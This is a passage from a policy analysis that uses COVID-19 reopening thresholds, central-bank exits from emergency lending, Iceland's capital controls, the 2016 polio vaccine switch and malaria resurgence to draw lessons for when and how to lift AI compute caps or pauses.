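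Li and colleagues also estimated that, in a resurgence, banning public events and gatherings of more than ten people would multiply R by about 0.71 after four weeks. Closing workplaces as well would lower the multiplier to 0.62. If a government has loosened its rules until R is 1.3, the first package brings R down to about 0.92, and the epidemic shrinks. If R has reached 1.5, the first package leaves it at about 1.07, and the government has to close workplaces too. This favors small steps, because officials can correct a small mistake with mild measures. However, the true multiplier for the first package could be anything from 0.55 to 0.93, and at the upper end the package would not control even the smaller resurgence.

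Officials could not assume that lifting a measure would reverse the effect of imposing it. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* tracks countries until May 2021 with a weekly index of how strict their rules were. In Europe, the reproductive number tended to fall after governments tightened the rules. After they loosened them, the results varied widely on every continent.

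The choice of signal also affects the delay. *Timing and Triggering of NPIs*, a paper for the UK government's scientific advisers, notes that intensive-care admissions peak one to two weeks later than the cases family doctors report. But too few doctors took part in the reporting scheme for officials to base local restrictions on it. Intensive-care figures were more complete, yet if officials waited for them after lifting a restriction, the 17 days and the extra week or two would use up most of England's four weeks.

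### Separate thresholds for tightening and loosening

Officials also have to decide which measurement should trigger a change in the rules. In March 2020, epidemiologists simulated two years of the epidemic in Great Britain. Sick people isolated and their households quarantined throughout. Social distancing and the closure of schools and universities began whenever the number of new COVID-19 patients in intensive care rose above one threshold, and stopped when it fell below a lower one. In one simulation the thresholds were 100 and 50 patients a week, and the distancing and closures were in force about two-thirds of the time.

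A government with a single threshold of 100 would keep reversing its decisions. Chance alone makes a weekly count that averages 100 vary by about 10 either way (roughly the square root of the average). A stable epidemic could produce 94 patients one week and 107 the next, so schools would reopen and then close again. A fall from 100 to 50 is five times the usual variation, so it almost certainly means the epidemic has shrunk.

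The gap between the thresholds for starting and ending restrictions would be useful even if the counts did not vary by chance. Restrictions bring the count down, so with a single threshold they would end as soon as they began to work. Suppose the count halves every two weeks under restrictions and doubles every two weeks without them, with no delay. If restrictions start at 100 and end at 50, the country alternates between two weeks with restrictions and two weeks without. If they end at 25 instead, each period lasts four weeks. People live under restrictions for half the time in both cases, but with the lower threshold the rules change half as often and there are fewer patients on average.

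The full simulation behaved in much the same way. The table shows estimated deaths over two years, assuming each infected person at first infects 2.4 others. Without any measures, the estimate was 510,000.

| On threshold (new intensive-care patients a week) | Off at 75% of the on threshold | Off at 50% | Off at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16,000 | 15,000 | 13,000 |
| 200 | 30,000 | 27,000 | 24,000 |
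| 400 | 51,000 | 46,000 | 39,000 |

Lowering the off threshold saved lives without changing the total share of time under restrictions, while lowering the on threshold saved many more lives but modestly increased that share. With the off threshold at 25 percent, acting at 100 patients instead of 400 cut deaths by two-thirds and raised the share of time under social distancing from 71 to 77 percent.

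The threshold for turning restrictions on has to be far below what hospitals can handle, because new restrictions take two to three weeks to affect the number of patients. If that number doubles every week, a government that acts at 100 patients a week may see 800 before the growth stops. In the simulation, acting at 400 led to a peak of about 4,900 occupied intensive-care beds, when Britain could provide about 5,000.

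The gap is politically awkward because, at 70 patients a week, the country is closed if the count is falling and open if it is rising, which is hard to explain to someone whose business is shut. The simulated government also obeyed its thresholds every time for two years, and each new round of restrictions worked as well as the last, but a real government could not count on either.

Setting a harder test for resuming work after a coordinated AI pause than for starting the pause follows the same approach as the COVID-19 example. That example suggests that the gap between the two tests should depend on how much results vary by chance and how long a pause takes to have any effect.

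### Published criteria and what governments did with them

Few governments committed to numerical criteria for lifting restrictions. In *Lessons learnt from easing COVID-19 restrictions*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared nine high-income countries and regions that had begun to reopen. They checked each for knowledge of how many people were infected, public cooperation, testing and tracing, spare hospital capacity, and border controls.

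| Place | How it organised the easing | Published indicator | Tests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Local triggers | 50 new cases per 100,000 people in a week | Over 150,000 |
| Japan | Triggers | 0.5 new cases per 100,000 people in a week | 6,000 in May, rising to 22,000 |
| South Korea | Three levels | 50 and 100 new cases a day | 20,000 |
| Hong Kong | Tightening and loosening with infections | Estimates of R | 4,500, rising to 10,000 |
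| England | Three phases | Estimates of R | Over 200,000 in theory |
| Norway | Changes on set dates | Estimates of R | No mass testing |
| New Zealand | Four alert levels | None | Increasing |
| Singapore | Three phases | None | 13,000 in June |
| Spain | Four phases | None | 40,000 in April |

(The text of the comparison gives Germany's limit as 50 cases a day for seven days, but the German rule counted the total for the week.)

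Under Germany's "emergency brake", the federal government let the states lift their lockdowns, but any district that exceeded a set threshold had to review whether to close again. A few districts exceeded it, many because of outbreaks in meatpacking plants. This showed a weakness of simple counts, since an outbreak in one factory could lead a whole district to close. South Korea's levels, as Han and colleagues list them, used the same thresholds for tightening and loosening, so a count that hovered around 100 could have moved the country back and forth between levels.

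A government could also reimpose restrictions without having published a numerical threshold. New Zealand went from its strictest alert level in March to its loosest in June. When infections returned, it moved Auckland back up to level 3 of 4 and the rest of the country to level 2. People already knew what each level meant, so the government did not have to design new restrictions in a hurry. The UK also had alert levels, but Han and colleagues were unsure whether it was using them.

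Spare hospital capacity gave some governments more room for error. Germany had 34 critical-care beds per 100,000 people before the pandemic, compared with 9.7 in Spain and 5.2 in Japan, and its intensive-care units never filled. A country with more beds can set a higher threshold for imposing restrictions, or take longer to decide. Several governments also turned conference centres into temporary hospitals and kept them on standby after the first wave.

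Han and colleagues concluded that no country should reopen without good surveillance and clear evidence that infections are under control, and that governments had often disregarded this. Their comparison describes policies in the summer of 2020 and was published before the winter waves that tested those policies. It cannot show which approach saved the most lives.

In April 2020, the White House's *Opening Up America Again* advised US states to reopen in three phases. Before starting, a state was meant to see 14-day declines in reports of flu-like and COVID-like illness, and in either confirmed cases or the share of tests that were positive. The guidelines also set conditions for hospitals. On paper, these criteria were stricter than England's tests, because anyone with the data could check most of them. But the guidelines had no legal force, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in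 *White House Issues Guidance on “Opening Up America Again”* (2020).

On the day he announced the criteria, President Trump suggested that 29 states might be nearly ready to ease their restrictions, some within a day, according to Law360's *Trump Outlines Phases Of COVID-19 Reopening Led By States* (2020). By early May, more than half of the states had begun to reopen or planned to soon, and a New York Times analysis found that most of these did not meet the criteria. Some local officials openly chose their own standards, according to the University of Tennessee Health Science Center's *Here’s Why Shelby County Felt Comfortable Differing from White House Recommendations*.

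The White House wrote the conditions, but governors made the decisions and were held responsible for closed businesses. A governor who waited for two weeks of falling cases could also see neighbouring states reopen without waiting. The 14-day window was probably too short to guide the later phases anyway, because it took 17 days for even 60 percent of the effect of lifting a restriction to become visible.

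### The easing of 2020 in the UK

Slow data had little to do with England's failure in 2020. None of the four UK governments had a strategy for leaving the first lockdown when they imposed it in March, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. On 4 July, ministers lifted most of England's restrictions, although advisers had warned that this was high-risk and that infections could spread faster. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland eased theirs more gradually, which the Inquiry thinks improved their chances of avoiding further lockdowns or needing only milder ones. But none of the four governments planned properly for a second wave.

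Infections rose in the autumn, and advisers called for new restrictions. The Welsh Government received this advice on 5 October and began a two-week lockdown 18 days later, on 23 October. If infections were doubling every two weeks, they would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 in that time. In Northern Ireland, ministers were politically divided and chose a four-week closure, although advisers had recommended six. England's government imposed weak restrictions and then a second national lockdown on 5 November. The Inquiry believes that a short lockdown in late September or early October could have shortened the November lockdown or made it unnecessary.

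Scotland acted quickly with strict local measures, and the Inquiry credits these with avoiding a nationwide lockdown in autumn 2020. Scotland still locked down in January 2021, after the more transmissible Alpha variant had spread. The Inquiry considers such a variant entirely foreseeable and criticises all four governments for waiting until infections were critical. The fourth test in England's roadmap, written a few weeks later, covered the risk from new variants.

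The written steps and tests probably contributed to the better result in 2021, because a minister who wanted to ignore Delta would have had to explain why the government was breaking its own published plan. But vaccines had also made delay much easier to defend. Waiting in the summer of 2020 had obvious downsides and no clear end, whereas a year later each week of delay protected a fairly predictable number of people.

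### What an AI regulator could count

Britain counted infections every day, and the number rose for weeks before hospitals filled. Even this much warning took work to achieve. In early 2020 the country tested so little that the virus spread undetected, and by 13 March officials realised there were several times as many cases as they had thought.

AI regulators have no measure comparable to a count of infections. Infections have to pass through 100 on the way to 10,000, so a threshold at 100 gives some warning, but a dangerous AI ability may be absent in one model and fully present in the next. A regulator may also learn about the ability only when someone uses it, possibly long after the developer finished training the model.

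This makes it hard to choose how long to wait between steps. England's five weeks consisted of a measured delay plus a week's notice. In the ten-government example, the governments raise the compute cap a second time only if outside testers find no model trained at the existing cap that evades monitoring. Suppose the testers check six weeks after that cap took effect, but the first training run of that size takes 90 days. No model trained at the cap would exist yet, so the testers would find no problem, and the governments could raise the cap without having learned whether such models evade monitoring.

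The governments could avoid this by starting the waiting period when developers finish the first models at the new limit and testers get access to them. They would still have to guess how long it should last. Li and colleagues could estimate the delay for COVID-19 because more than a hundred countries had changed their rules and counted infections in roughly the same way. Nobody has data of this kind for a compute cap. There is also no counterpart to the vaccination schedule, since another four weeks of safety research might produce a great deal or nothing.

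Regulators could create a partial substitute by giving every new model the same tests and setting separate score thresholds for imposing and lifting restrictions. This would give them warning of abilities that improve gradually, if the tests covered those abilities.

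## Whether withdrawal brings the crisis back: ending emergency measures in finance

Unlike the virus when England reopened in 2021, investors react to what officials announce. If a central bank hints that it will stop lending, companies that depend on its loans may find that nobody else will lend to them either, weeks before the central bank has changed anything. So officials who withdraw a financial measure at a sensible time can still cause harm by doing it badly.

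Most emergency measures in finance provide support, while AI pauses and caps impose restrictions. Companies that receive cheap loans usually want them to continue, whereas developers under a compute cap want it lifted. Ending support can ruin firms that rely on it, while ending a restriction can release whatever it was holding back. Two of the measures below, Iceland's controls on moving money abroad and a British rule on bank capital, are restrictions, so they are closer to AI limits. But central banks have put more thought into ending their loans, and some of their methods might be worth copying.

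### Too early or too late

By April 2021, governments had spent a year supporting their economies with loan guarantees, wage subsidies and permission to postpone debt payments. In *COVID-19 support measures* (2021), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the main economies, compared the risks of ending this support too early with those of ending it too late.

When support ends too early, markets soon fall and sound companies that are short of cash go bankrupt. The danger is greatest when several measures end together. The five largest euro-area countries had originally planned to end so much support at around the same time that their output would have fallen by about 2 percent on average, according to simulations that the Board cites.

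The damage from ending emergency support too late builds up slowly. Banks check borrowers less carefully when the state guarantees the loans, and companies that can't cover their interest payments survive and take workers and credit from better ones. Governments come under pressure to continue because only the harm from stopping is visible. Even so, most authorities thought stopping too early was the worse mistake, because a government can still end a subsidy a few months late but can't easily rebuild a bankrupt company.

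Caution makes sense when lifting AI restrictions too, since model weights that have spread are just as hard to recover. But financial officials who withdraw emergency measures too early can usually tell from market prices within days, while AI regulators have no comparable signal.

The Board describes several ways to withdraw support gradually. Governments can limit it to those who need it most, make recipients apply for it, worsen the terms step by step, or end different measures at different times. In Singapore, small businesses had been allowed to stop repaying the principal on their loans. The authorities then worked with banks to require repayment of 20 percent of the usual amount, which also let the banks see which businesses managed it.

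Some measures are also much easier to restore than others. Regulators can reissue guidance to capital markets quickly, but a new loan guarantee scheme may need legislation. This suggests ending the easily restored measures first. For AI, that would mean reopening public access to an existing model before allowing larger training runs.

### Loans that borrowers choose to leave

In 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, designed a loan programme that shrank without anyone having to cut it. Large companies often raise cash for wages and other running costs by selling commercial paper, a promise to repay within days or months. They usually repay old paper by selling new paper, so they can struggle to repay if buyers disappear.

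Buyers of commercial paper began to disappear after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008. Within about a month the amount outstanding fell from $1.8 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and investors would buy most new paper only if it matured within four days. On October 7 the Fed announced that it would buy three-month paper from US issuers with top credit ratings, and it made its first purchases on October 27.

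Adrian, Kimbrough and Marchioni (2011) explain in *The Federal Reserve's Commercial Paper Funding Facility* that the price of borrowing mattered most. It had to be lower than the rates companies faced in the panic, but high enough that they would leave the facility when the panic ended. The Fed charged 2 percentage points above a market benchmark for ordinary commercial paper and 3 points for paper backed by assets such as consumer loans. Companies also paid a registration fee, even if they never borrowed.

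Borrowing from the Fed was a good deal at first. The Fed held $144 billion of commercial paper after a week and about $350 billion, a fifth of the market, in January 2009. By spring, top-rated companies outside finance could borrow more cheaply from private investors, at 0.21 percent compared with the Fed's basic rate of 1.21 percent, according to Treasury & Risk's *AFP Asks Fed to Expand Commercial Paper Facility* (2009). The Fed also added a surcharge of one percentage point for ordinary paper, so such a company would have paid about $500,000 extra to borrow $100 million from the Fed for three months.

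The Fed meant to close its Commercial Paper Funding Facility in April 2009 and postponed the date twice, but the delays did little harm because borrowers were leaving anyway. When it announced the second delay, the Fed described the facility's rates as "increasingly unattractive for many borrowers", according to the Yale New Bagehot Project's *Commercial Paper Funding Facility (US)*. The facility held only about $10 billion by December 2009, and about 1 percent of the market when it expired on February 1, 2010. Every borrower repaid, and the Fed earned about $5 billion.

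The weakness of this design is that the borrowers in most difficulty leave last. In the second half of 2009, the average market rate on top-rated asset-backed paper was about a third of a percentage point, yet some issuers kept paying the Fed roughly ten times as much, presumably because private investors didn't want their paper. Adrian and colleagues report that policymakers worried about what would happen if these issuers could not repay when the programme ended. They were able to repay, but a central bank with more such borrowers would have had to choose between keeping the programme open and letting them fail.

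### When the announcement does the damage

The Fed's bond purchases had no exit of this kind. By 2013 the Fed was buying $85 billion of government and mortgage bonds a month to hold down long-term interest rates, and the purchases would continue until it decided to stop. On May 22 its chairman, Ben Bernanke, told Congress that the Fed was in no rush to end them. In answer to a question, he said the Fed might slow them within its next few meetings.

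The yield on ten-year government bonds, the return investors demand for lending to the government, passed 2 percent that day, as ThinkAdvisor's *Bernanke Talks and 10-Year Treasury Yield Zooms Past 2%* (2013) reported. It had been 1.66 percent on May 1, according to Federal Reserve data, and by early September it was close to 3 percent. When yields rise, existing bonds lose value. A ten-year bond paying 2 percent a year loses about 8.5 percent of its value if investors start to demand 3 percent. Investors drove bond prices down while the Fed was still buying as many bonds as before.

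Bond prices depend on what investors expect the Fed to buy, so they respond at once to news about future purchases. Many investors also concluded that the Fed would raise short-term interest rates sooner, though Bernanke had not said so. *Lessons from the Taper Tantrum* (Neely, 2014) attributes Bernanke's remarks to good news about the economy. The episode is called the taper tantrum because slowing the purchases was known as tapering.

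The US economy kept growing with little visible damage. Countries such as India and Indonesia, which had no say in the Fed's decision, suffered more, because investors moved money back to the United States and their currencies fell sharply.

Slowing the bond purchases disrupted markets much less than talking about slowing them. At each of seven consecutive meetings starting in December 2013, the Fed announced that it would cut its monthly purchases by another $10 billion, and it ended them in October 2014. Over that time the ten-year Treasury yield fell from about 3 percent to about 2.3 percent. Cheaper oil and weak growth in Europe explain part of the fall, so it doesn't prove that the regular steps kept investors calm. The Financial Stability Board also warns against drawing general lessons from one event.

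Bernanke had handled an earlier exit more smoothly. In March 2010, when crisis lending had fallen from $1.5 trillion to about $71 billion, he told Congress that closing the lending programmes did not mean the Fed was about to raise interest rates. *Federal Reserve's exit strategy* (Bernanke, 2010) explains that the programmes were closed because markets had recovered, and lists the tools the Fed would use later to tighten policy. The exit was also easier because few borrowers were left to object.

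Officials who can't yet name an end date can still help people plan. The Board suggests that they announce when they will next decide, or promise not to withdraw a measure before a certain date. They can also publish the figures they are watching. Committing to thresholds makes it easier for them to resist political pressure, but harder to respond to something the thresholds left out.

### Closing a programme that hardly anyone used

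In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Fed revived its commercial paper programme. Boyarchenko, Crump and colleagues (2022) found that this was much easier than building one from scratch, because staff could reuse the legal and trading arrangements from 2008. The first purchases still came 28 days after the announcement, compared with 20 days in 2008.

The delay mattered less than it might have, because some borrowing costs fell before the Fed bought anything. For top-rated companies outside finance, the premium on one-week paper fell from 1.17 percentage points on the day of the announcement to 0.11 points on the day purchases began. The premium on three-month paper kept rising for two more weeks, and the Fed was taking many other steps at the time, so the programme accounts for only part of the fall. At its peak the programme held $4.3 billion, about an eightieth of the 2009 figure.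 Boyarchenko and colleagues do not consider this low use a failure, because investors who know that a company can turn to the Fed have less reason to stop lending to it.

The same argument became a political dispute later that year. Five newer programmes supported medium-sized businesses, local governments, and the markets for corporate bonds and consumer loans. The Treasury had approved $195 billion to cover possible losses, enough to support about $2 trillion of lending, but the Fed had lent only $25 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury Seeks to Wind Down Emergency Credit Facilities* (2020).

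On November 19, 2020, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin asked the Fed to return the unused money and let the five programmes end on December 31. The U.S. Treasury (2020) said that Congress had intended them to stop then and could now spend $455 billion on other things. Mnuchin extended four other programmes, including the one for commercial paper, by 90 days.

The Fed publicly objected to closing five of its emergency lending programs and said it would rather keep all of them. Axios' *Emergency Fed lending programs to expire under Mnuchin* (2020) reported concern that closing the five would make similar help harder to revive. Brookings' *What's next for the Treasury-Fed COVID-19 lending facilities* disputes Mnuchin's reading of the law, arguing that the Treasury could not make new commitments after December 31 but did not have to take back money it had already committed.

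The Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, gave way the next day. His reply, *Letter from Chair Powell to Secretary Mnuchin regarding emergency lending facilities* (2020), pointed out that the Treasury could also fund emergency lending from the Exchange Stabilization Fund. The fund held about $74 billion, according to Banking Dive.

Congress then restricted that source too. A law signed on December 27, 2020 took back $429 billion and barred the Treasury from using the fund to back programmes "the same as" those that were closing, except for the consumer loan programme. Senator Pat Toomey had wanted to bar "similar" programmes as well, which might have prevented the Fed from responding to the next crisis in any comparable way. The narrower wording left room for new designs, and in March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Fed set up a different lending programme with $25 billion from the same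 fund.

Credit markets stayed calm after the closures, but vaccines had just arrived, so this was an easy test. The dispute shows how withdrawing a measure can also weaken the power to bring it back. A measure that works by being available looks like waste in a budget, and opponents of the power have a good opportunity to limit it. Congress also limited the Fed's power after the previous crisis, and since 2010 the Fed has needed the Treasury secretary's approval to set up an emergency lending programme. An AI inspectorate with no cap to enforce would be equally vulnerable to budget cuts and new limits on its power.

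### Iceland's capital controls

Iceland's three largest banks failed within days of each other in October 2008, and the króna collapsed. The next month the government restricted transfers of money out of the country, with the support of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The restrictions were meant to be temporary, but the government did not lift the last general limits until March 2017.

Iceland took so long to lift its capital controls because three groups wanted to move money abroad, and the króna would probably have collapsed again if they had all done so at once. The first was the failed banks' estates, which owed money to foreign creditors. The second was foreign investors who had bought krónur before the crisis to earn Iceland's high interest rates, and whose holdings were known as offshore krónur. The third was Icelanders and their pension funds.

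Nobody knew how much money Icelanders would move abroad once the controls ended. The central bank estimated 10 to 30 percent of a year's national output, while the IMF's estimates ranged from 35 percent to 170 percent if people panicked, according to Central Banking's *The role of reserves in Iceland's post-crisis recovery*. Keeping the controls added to the problem each year, because the pension funds kept growing but could not buy foreign assets, which increased the amount they would want to invest abroad later.

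The plan that finally worked for lifting Iceland's capital controls dated from 2015. The World Economic Forum's *Why Iceland can now remove capital controls* (2015) describes its two tracks, one for the failed banks' estates and one for offshore krónur. The government dealt with foreign investors first, on terms unfavorable to them, so that their money could not rush out at the same time as everyone else's.

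| Who | What they could do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Failed banks' estates | Pay foreign creditors after giving up part of their Icelandic assets, or else pay a 39% tax | Around the end of 2015 |
| Holders of offshore krónur | Sell them to the central bank at 190 krónur per euro, far worse than the market rate | June 2016 |
| Residents | Transfer money abroad up to a ceiling | January 2017 |
| Residents, companies and pension funds | Invest abroad freely | March 2017 |

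The króna did not collapse. By then a tourism boom had brought in a lot of foreign currency, so the order of the steps only partly explains this. The Government of Iceland (2017) also kept limits on the kind of foreign investment that had caused the trouble. Under a rule from June 2016, foreigners who bought certain Icelandic bonds had to put 40 percent of the money in an account that paid no interest. The central bank reduced the share to zero in 2019.

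The plan's one costly flaw was that it rewarded people for holding out. Many holders of offshore krónur refused to sell at 190 per euro, and in March 2017 the central bank offered to buy from them at 137.5. They could then get 38 percent more euros per króna than those who had sold nine months earlier. When officials soften their terms for people who refuse them, they give everyone a reason to refuse next time. Developers would have the same reason to hold out if a regulator kept weakening a safety condition that they had failed to meet.

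### A restriction that falls at once and rises slowly

Banks fund part of their lending with capital, money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators set a minimum, and in Britain a committee at the Bank of England can add a further, adjustable requirement called the countercyclical capital buffer. The Bank of England's *The countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)* explains that the committee raises the buffer when risks are growing and lets banks use it when those risks materialise. At a rate of 1 percent, a bank with £100 billion of loans and other assets, adjusted for risk, needs an extra £1 billion of capital.

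In March 2020 the committee cut the rate from 1 percent to zero with immediate effect. The rate had been due to reach 2 percent that December. The cut released £23 billion of capital, enough to support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Summary and Record* (2020).

The committee also said it expected to keep the rate at zero for at least a year. Increases normally take effect 12 months after the committee announces them, so banks could expect no buffer requirement until March 2022. Without this assurance, a cautious bank might have kept the spare capital in case the requirement returned. The committee ended up waiting more than a year before announcing an increase.

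| Decision | New rate | In force |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 0% | Immediately |
| December 2021 | 1% | December 2022 |
| July 2022 | 2% | July 2023 |

Restoring the buffer to its planned level therefore took 40 months, which gave banks time to build up capital from profits instead of cutting their lending. The committee did not need a new law, because its power to set the rate had never lapsed. It aims for a rate of about 2 percent in normal times so that it can lower the rate in a crisis.

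This is a working example of a lasting rule with an adjustable limit. The Bank loosens the limit in a crisis and tightens it in calm periods, when it has time to give a year's notice. An AI regulator would instead have to tighten its limit in a crisis, and with a year's notice a developer could complete four 90-day training runs before the new limit applied. The regulator would therefore need to tighten quickly and loosen slowly, as suggested earlier for the ten governments' inspectorate.

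### What could work for AI limits

Publishing the order of the steps in advance would probably help with AI too. Bond investors coped much better with a series of cuts of known size than with a hint that cuts were coming, and Iceland could lift its capital controls safely once it had dealt with the groups most eager to move their money out. The Financial Stability Board's warning about withdrawing emergency measures suddenly is another reason for the ten governments to rethink their last step, which removes the cap all at once.

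Announcing when a measure will end is riskier than announcing how large the next step will be. A company that knows when the Fed will stop lending uses the time to find another lender, which is what the Fed wants, but a developer waiting for a cap to end may stockpile chips. Governments could instead announce the size of the next step and when they will decide whether to take it.

Pricing is harder to copy. Companies left the Fed's programme in 2009 because private investors were willing to risk their own money on them, which was good evidence that they no longer needed help. If the ten governments let developers exceed the cap for a fee of $100 million, the developers expecting the largest profits would pay, and they might have the most dangerous models.

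A closer equivalent would be the compulsory liability insurance that Matthew Barnett suggested in 2023. An insurer that had to pay for any harm would charge less for a safer model, so developers could get out of a restriction by reducing the danger. This might work for moderate harms such as a damaging cyberattack, but not for the catastrophes that lead people to propose a cap, because no insurer could pay for them.

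The power to reinstate emergency measures matters at least as much for AI as for finance. Investors who believe the Fed will step in again have less reason to panic, so the belief alone can prevent a crisis. In AI, such expectations could have the opposite effect, because developers who believe a cap will return have a reason to train their largest models before it does. Governments could remove much of that incentive by applying a reinstated cap to training runs already under way and to models finished since the cap was lifted.

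## Whether lifted measures can be brought back: polio, malaria, virus research and Iran sanctions

When the Federal Reserve revived its commercial paper programme in 2020, it could create the money it needed and reuse arrangements from 2008. Few other bodies can bring back a measure so easily. They need the legal power to act, physical means such as vaccines, insecticide or inspection equipment, and people who know how to use them. If any of these has been lost, officials may not find out until the danger returns.

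Legal power is the easiest to keep, because a law stays in force until someone repeals it or it expires. Physical stocks run down or go out of date, and factories stop making products that nobody orders. Skilled people find other work when their programme shrinks, and their successors may never have handled an emergency.

Polio vaccination and malaria control protect people instead of restricting them, but officials who stop them face the same problem of restarting in time.

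### The polio vaccine switch

Oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which vaccinated children pass on to others. This usually helps by spreading immunity, but where few children are immune, the virus can circulate long enough to regain its ability to paralyse. Until 2016 the standard oral vaccine covered three types of polio. Nobody had found wild type 2 virus since 1999, yet type 2 accounted for more than 97 percent of the 686 cases of paralysis from circulating vaccine virus since 2006, according to *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015). Health officials concluded that the type 2 component was doing more harm than good.

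In April 2016, 155 countries and territories withdrew the type 2 component of the oral polio vaccine within about two weeks. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes the World Health Organization (WHO), had set conditions for the switch years earlier. It later commissioned two outside experts to find out what had gone wrong. Their report, *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024), compared each condition with the facts. The table shows the main conditions.

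| Condition | Result | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|---|
| Wild type 2 virus eradicated | Met | A global commission confirmed it in September 2015 |
| No persistent outbreak of type 2 vaccine virus | Not met | Nigeria reported virus in Borno state on April 28, 2016 |
| Stockpile of type 2 vaccine for outbreaks | Not met | 519 million doses, against 750 million planned |
| Capacity to respond to outbreaks | Not met | Countries could not carry out the planned number of vaccination rounds |
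| Surveillance able to detect outbreaks | Not met | Seven outbreaks were spreading undetected |
| At least one dose of injected vaccine in every country's schedule | Not met | GPEI had about half the supply it needed |
| Enough oral vaccine against types 1 and 3 | Met | No shortages |

GPEI went ahead anyway, and evaluations soon after the switch reported that it had largely met its conditions. Molodecky and Sutter are not quite consistent either, since elsewhere in their report they call the condition about persistent outbreaks "largely met". Their reason is that the condition applied to March to September 2015, and the Borno virus was discovered only during the switch. Written conditions did not prevent disagreement about whether GPEI had met them.

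### A stockpile that ran short

GPEI kept a separate type 2 vaccine in stock for outbreaks, which countries could use once WHO's director-general released it, according to *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024*. The authority to respond therefore remained after the switch, but the supply was too small. Planners had expected three outbreaks in the first year and fewer after that. Only 100 million of the 519 million doses were in vials, and the rest was bulk vaccine that manufacturers still had to bottle. Manufacturers had also stopped making type 2 bulk vaccine because the virus in it was now subject to strict containment rules.

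As vaccine ran short, GPEI halved both the recommended number of vaccination rounds and the minimum population each response should reach. Between the third and fourth years after the switch, cases of paralysis rose from 84 in seven countries to 544 in 21, but countries used about 110 million doses in both years. In the fourth year, 42 percent of virus detections were in places that recent vaccination rounds had missed. Supply recovered in the fifth year, when countries used more than 400 million doses, but by then the outbreaks were paralysing over 1,000 children a year.

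The outbreak vaccine also contained live virus, so using it could start new outbreaks. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has had 26 separate outbreak strains since the switch, 22 of them from type 2 vaccine used within the country. The danger grew each year because children born after the switch had never received the type 2 component, and the vaccine virus spread more easily among them. Restarting type 2 vaccination was therefore riskier than continuing it would have been. A more stable vaccine became available in March 2021, but by May 2024 it had produced at least 15 new strains.

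In principle, GPEI could have reversed the switch by putting type 2 back into the routine vaccine. Molodecky and Sutter think the containment rules limited this option because GPEI applied them too early. The rules made sense for a world without type 2 virus, but they also stopped production of the vaccine needed to eliminate it.

By contrast, countries ended routine smallpox vaccination after eradicating the disease, but governments kept vaccine stocks, and two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, kept the virus for research. When mpox, a related disease, spread in 2022, governments could use vaccine they had bought in case smallpox returned.

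### Teams that stayed and teams that left

Vaccine was of little use without people who could deliver it quickly. After 44 percent of detections in the fourth year, more than three months passed before the next local vaccination round. Some countries had delayed to wait for the new vaccine, which GPEI's messages had led them to think was much safer.

Pakistan and Nigeria had both stopped type 2 outbreaks before, but Pakistan stayed better prepared to respond to new ones. It still had wild type 1 polio, so it kept its vaccinators and supervisors in practice, and it stopped type 2 twice after the switch. Nigeria recorded its last wild case in 2016. GPEI then planned to end preventive campaigns in countries without wild polio, and Nigeria became less able to respond quickly. A single strain that appeared there in July 2020 had caused more than 760 cases in 15 countries by 2024.

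Pakistan's success was partial, since its second outbreak lasted two years and, together with Afghanistan's, paralysed more than 500 children. Pakistan also used a lot of injected vaccine, and COVID-19 lockdowns may have slowed the virus. Still, the comparison suggests that a country keeps its ability to respond mainly by continuing to have the disease.

GPEI's leaders were also slow to recognise that the switch was failing. They had not defined failure in advance or scheduled a formal review, and the full evaluation came nearly eight years later. Molodecky and Sutter believe a review after two or three years could have corrected the response before the virus became established in many countries.

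### What the switch cost

In the six years before the switch, type 2 vaccine virus caused 318 cases in 15 countries. In the eight years after it, the virus infected 53 countries and paralysed more than 3,300 children, and GPEI spent more than $1.8 billion responding to outbreaks. Molodecky and Sutter conclude that "the switch was a failure". The April draft that GPEI (2024) published had called it "an unqualified failure".

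Keeping the old vaccine would have harmed children too. It directly caused around 200 to 400 cases of paralysis a year, and GPEI's *OPV Cessation* attributes up to 38 percent of such cases to type 2. Over eight years, that comes to at most about 1,200 children. If outbreaks had continued at their earlier rate, they would have added about 400 cases. The total would then have been about 1,600, roughly half the number after the switch. This estimate is rough, because outbreaks might have grown anyway as GPEI held fewer preventive campaigns.

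The evaluators mainly blame the slow and limited response to outbreaks, not the decision to withdraw type 2. They think the result would have been very different if Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had stopped their first outbreaks as quickly as Pakistan and Syria did. On this view, the withdrawal was a reasonable risk for a programme that could respond well, but GPEI had overestimated its ability to do so.

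### Why malaria came back

Malaria programmes have a longer record of stopping too soon. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Malaria resurgence*, searched the medical literature for places where malaria had risen again after control measures had reduced it. They found 75 such resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. Their sources attributed 68 of them, or 91 percent, at least partly to weaker control programmes. Only 24 involved resistance to drugs or insecticides.

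Programmes often weakened for more than one reason. Money ran short in 37 of the 68 cases. (The paper's abstract gives 39 for the slightly broader category of resource constraints.) Complacency or poor management contributed to 32 cases, and war or disaster to 17. Officials stopped the programme on purpose in 17 cases, often because it was a pilot with a fixed end. Communities stopped cooperating in seven cases, and the reason was unclear from the sources in seven.

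Cohen and colleagues explain why stopping malaria control is dangerous even when there are few cases. Each place has a level of malaria that its climate, mosquitoes and living conditions would sustain without any control. Spraying houses with insecticide pushes malaria below that level but usually doesn't change the level, so malaria returns when the spraying ends. Few cases may therefore mean that the programme is working, but a finance ministry may conclude that it is no longer needed.

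Thailand's foreign donors seem to have made this mistake. In 1969 only 1.7 percent of blood samples tested positive for malaria, and donors phased out their support the following year. Within six years, 8 percent of samples tested positive. In Swaziland (now Eswatini), malaria had become so rare in the 1950s that officials no longer considered it a public health problem. The control programme shrank from 36 staff to seven by the end of the 1960s, and epidemics with thousands of cases followed.

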